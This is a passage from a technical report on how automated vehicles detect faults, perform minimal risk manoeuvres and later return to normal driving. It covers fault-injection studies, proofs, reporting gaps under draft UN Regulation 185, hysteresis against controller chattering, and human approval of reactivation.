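Engineers often combine fault injection with simulation. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. They ran 8,695 simulations with normal perception and 9,661 with false perception. They created the false perception by altering the information the perception software passes to the driving software, rather than by breaking a particular sensor.

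Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift each significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift, the sixth type of error, did not cause a statistically significant increase in collisions, but it reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. Counting only collisions would not have revealed this loss of safety margin.

This method suits anomalous inputs because engineers don't need to know what caused the error. However, it doesn't show how often such errors occur on real roads, and the results come from a single type of junction. The results help engineers choose which errors to test a fallback against, but don't establish that any particular fallback works.

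Other studies search for the point at which a system fails. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a simulated racing car that starts at 270 km/h, 100 metres behind an opponent travelling at 220 km/h. As the car began to overtake, testers removed all satellite and optical measurements and delayed the remaining motion and lidar-based estimates by 0.1 seconds. The car wobbled, completed the pass and stopped safely. In another version of the test, it lost track of its position and hit the opponent. Engineers can find the point of failure by making the fault gradually worse between runs.

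*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) automates the search for faults with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies the most promising ones. It found camera and lidar faults that made Baidu's Apollo driving software violate safety requirements, and the team also ran physical experiments to check the findings. Because the algorithm looks for failures, the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary driving.

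The test route also affects how well a fallback appears to work. In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026), a simulated robot lost the line it was following 119 times. It recovered just by spinning in 53% of cases on a course with narrow turns, but in only 10% on a smooth oval. Similarly, if a car's ability to stop is tested only on straight roads, the tests may never cover the steering it needs on a bend.

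### Track tests, proofs and field records

ISO's 2024 standard has test procedures only for the two simplest stops, but a draft second part would add procedures for stopping on the shoulder, according to Kröger and Brettin.

Track tests can't cover every combination of fault, weather and traffic, so manufacturers must choose which to run. In guidance proposed on 30 April 2026, the European Commission encourages them to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number. The revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing sample sizes. This omission is partly justified, because scenarios picked by engineers are not a random sample. But without a statistical argument, even many passed tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

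A formal proof can cover far more situations than tests on a track. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes methods that generate a supervisor directly from formal requirements. The supervisor is guaranteed to select the correct fallback once the system detects a fault. The guarantee doesn't cover faults that the system misses, and according to the review, a fail-safe manoeuvre can itself cause a collision when other road users break the rules.

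Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the fallback works safely from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. They also recommend checking that the assumed operating conditions match the real ones. For a braking controller, this means proving that it works on a wet bend as well as on a straight road, and confirming that the assumed grip is realistic.

Field records can reveal wrong assumptions only if they include the right details. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) covers the time, place and causes of each failure. Its nine categories of cause include software, hardware, weather and loss of communication. The template doesn't cover how the fallback ended, and it has no separate category for failures caused by an unfamiliar scene rather than faulty equipment. Manufacturers of privately owned vehicles may leave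 out the time and place.

### Measuring the start, the manoeuvre and the stopping place

A single success rate can hide where a fallback goes wrong. Three measures would separate the stages:

- **Start:** in what share of the situations that require an MRM does the vehicle begin one in time?
- **Completion:** what share of those manoeuvres end in a controlled stop without a collision or near miss?
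- **Stopping place:** what share of the completed manoeuvres end somewhere acceptable, such as outside an active traffic lane when the road and the rest of the vehicle allow it?

Suppose 1,000 situations require an MRM. The vehicle starts 990 in time, completes 970 of those and stops in an acceptable place in 776. It completes 98% of the MRMs it starts in time, but the fallback fully succeeds in only 78% of the situations. A company should also count needless activations, because a car that often stops unnecessarily could still score well on all three measures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly examines false rejections and the limits of fallback recovery separately from final success.

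Near misses need an objective definition. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to the UN working group. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Either measure could help identify a minimal risk maneuver that forced another driver to brake hard, although a threshold based on ordinary driving may need adjusting for a car that is stopping on purpose.

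A good stopping place isn't enough to show that the vehicle chose well. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* points out that any manoeuvre can happen to end in a minimal risk condition (MRC), even one that ignores the surroundings. A car that brakes blindly may stop safely only because the lane is empty, so testers should repeat the manoeuvre with traffic nearby.

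### What manufacturers must report under Regulation 185

The draft UN Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report certain events, including an automated driving system's failure to reach an MRC when one is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in its proposal of 26 April 2026 that manufacturers need not report an MRC that the vehicle reached in an unsafe place or after conflicts with other road users on the way.

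Other reporting requirements may cover some of these cases. The table combines SAE's reading with proposed guidance, so the final interpretation could differ.

| Event | Reportable as a failure to reach an MRC? | Other possible ground for a report |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle needs an MRC but never reaches one | Yes | A system failure, if one caused it |
| It stops in a fast lane without a collision | No | Repeated non-compliance or an unreasonable risk |
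| It forces another driver to brake hard, then stops | No | Repeated non-compliance or an unreasonable risk |
| It hits another vehicle, then reaches an MRC | No | A critical occurrence |

According to GlobalAutoRegs, collisions are reportable as critical occurrences. Proposed UNECE guidance also covers lost redundancy, degraded computing and hardware failures that compromise the vehicle's ability to drive. A UNECE proposal would include systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements. The clearest gap in reporting is therefore a single bad stop that does not cause a crash.

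In the example with 1,000 situations, manufacturers would have to report at most 30 as failures to reach an MRC. The 194 completed manoeuvres that ended in unacceptable places would not count as such failures, though they could give early warning of a design problem, especially if they cluster at the same kind of junction.

Requiring companies to report stops in "unsafe" places would be difficult while the regulation doesn't define "unsafe", because companies would apply different standards. It would be simpler to record every MRM, along with the type of place where the vehicle stopped, the speed of nearby traffic and how long the vehicle stayed there. Regulators could then judge all the stops by a common standard, and could still use the older data if they later changed that standard.

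### Why a system can switch back and forth

If a system uses the same threshold to switch to the fallback and to return control to the normal function, small changes in a measurement can cause chattering, or rapid alternation between the two. Suppose the motorway car slows to 57 km/h when its trusted sight distance falls below 50 metres, and speeds up as soon as that distance rises above 50. In patchy fog, the estimate might vary between 45 and 55 metres, so the car would repeatedly brake and accelerate.

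Chattering, or rapid switching between the normal and fallback controllers, wears out actuators and confuses drivers behind. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that it can also make a vehicle unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. For example, each controller may need a second to settle the steering, but the system switches to the other one before that second has passed.

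The usual solution combines a stricter condition for returning, called hysteresis, with a waiting time. The car could slow down when the distance fell below 50 metres but speed up only after it had stayed above 70 metres for 15 seconds. If clear gaps in the fog last 5 seconds on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, only about one in 20 would last long enough to trigger a premature return. Driving at 57 instead of 100 km/h for those 15 seconds adds about 6 seconds to the trip.

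*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) bases the return condition on how quickly the safety margin *h* is changing. If the designers want to avoid another switch for a time *T*, the main part of the condition is:

*h* ≥ *T* |d*h*/d*t*|

If the margin is 20 metres and changing by 4 metres a second, it could disappear in 5 seconds. With *T* = 10 seconds, the system would wait until the margin reached 40 metres or changed more slowly. This makes another switch unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out would require assuming the fastest possible change, which could leave the fallback in control longer than necessary.

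A short wait before resuming normal operation can cause instability, while a long one makes the system slow to respond, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) notes that waiting also gives the normal controller a better state to start from.

The wait should apply only to the return to normal operation. If a car had to stay in normal mode for 15 seconds after every switch, it couldn't switch to the fallback when a new danger appeared during that time. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) found that minimum times in each mode are incompatible with its safety guarantee, so it instead blends the two controllers' commands to make switches less frequent.

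### Automatic return, human approval or inspection?

| Return | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | After a mild reaction to a passing cause, such as a shower | The vehicle may wrongly conclude that the cause is gone |
| After human approval | After a stop, when the cause appears to be gone | The operator may have poor data or make a mistake |
| After inspection | After a collision, lost redundancy or repeated unexplained alarms | The vehicle is out of service for longer |

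Returning to normal operation automatically works best when the vehicle has only slowed down, because a wrong decision is then easy to reverse. It is riskier after a stop, as when the Cruise taxi moved again, or while the data are still unreliable, as when Air France 447's flight director reappeared.

The rules differ on whether a stopped vehicle needs human approval before it resumes driving. Under EU law, the vehicle's own checks can be enough, while the ISO standard requires a person to approve. According to Kröger and Brettin, German and Swiss rules require the operator to review the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes for rejoining traffic. If the vehicle can't leave its minimal risk condition by itself, Switzerland allows only a driver on site to move it.

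Human approval adds most when the operator has independent evidence. Suppose the fault is still present in 20% of stopped cars, and the self-check detects 90% of those faults without rejecting any healthy cars. About 2.4% of the cars that pass will have the fault. An operator who looks at other data and catches three-quarters of the remaining faults reduces that share to about 0.6%, while one who sees only the self-check result leaves it at 2.4%.

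Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, because they may have to switch suddenly from monotonous monitoring to a complicated decision with incomplete data. An operator may also be responsible for several vehicles. Operators should therefore be able to refuse a vehicle's return to normal operation without having to prove that something is wrong, and they should keep watching the vehicle after it rejoins traffic.

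Some faults can pass both checks. Nascimento and colleagues give the example of an unstable lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. It may work after the car cools at the roadside, then fail again on the motorway. Repeated alarms from the same sensor should therefore lead to an inspection, even if the sensor passes every check in between. A brief data error that never recurs is less worrying, but the car should still record it so that engineers can recognise a pattern.

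A car that can stop safely after a fault may not be fit to keep driving. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) examined whether a Level 4 car would still have enough sensor coverage in every direction after a fault. Removing individual sensors from the design caused 292 additional coverage failures under the baseline requirements, but 73 when the car only had to perform a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) after any sensing fault. A car that has lost a sensor may therefore have enough coverage to reach the shoulder but not to rejoin traffic. It should wait for repair or drive on only within tighter limits, such as a low speed on quiet roads.

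The UN rules do not fully settle when an automated vehicle may resume normal operation. In October 2026, the UK listed the lack of provisions for reactivation after a fault clears as one of the problems to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a separate paper, the UK asks when an automated driving feature should be deactivated after an MRC. Until the rules cover these points, one manufacturer could let a car resume as soon as a warning disappears, while another could require a workshop visit for the same fault.

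A useful rule would require each manufacturer to specify which type of return is permitted after each kind of fallback, and to test the return as well as the stop. In one test of the motorway car, testers could cover the camera with mud, clean it after the car has stopped, and cover it again just as the car rejoins traffic. The car should be able to abandon the return while it still has room to stop on the shoulder.
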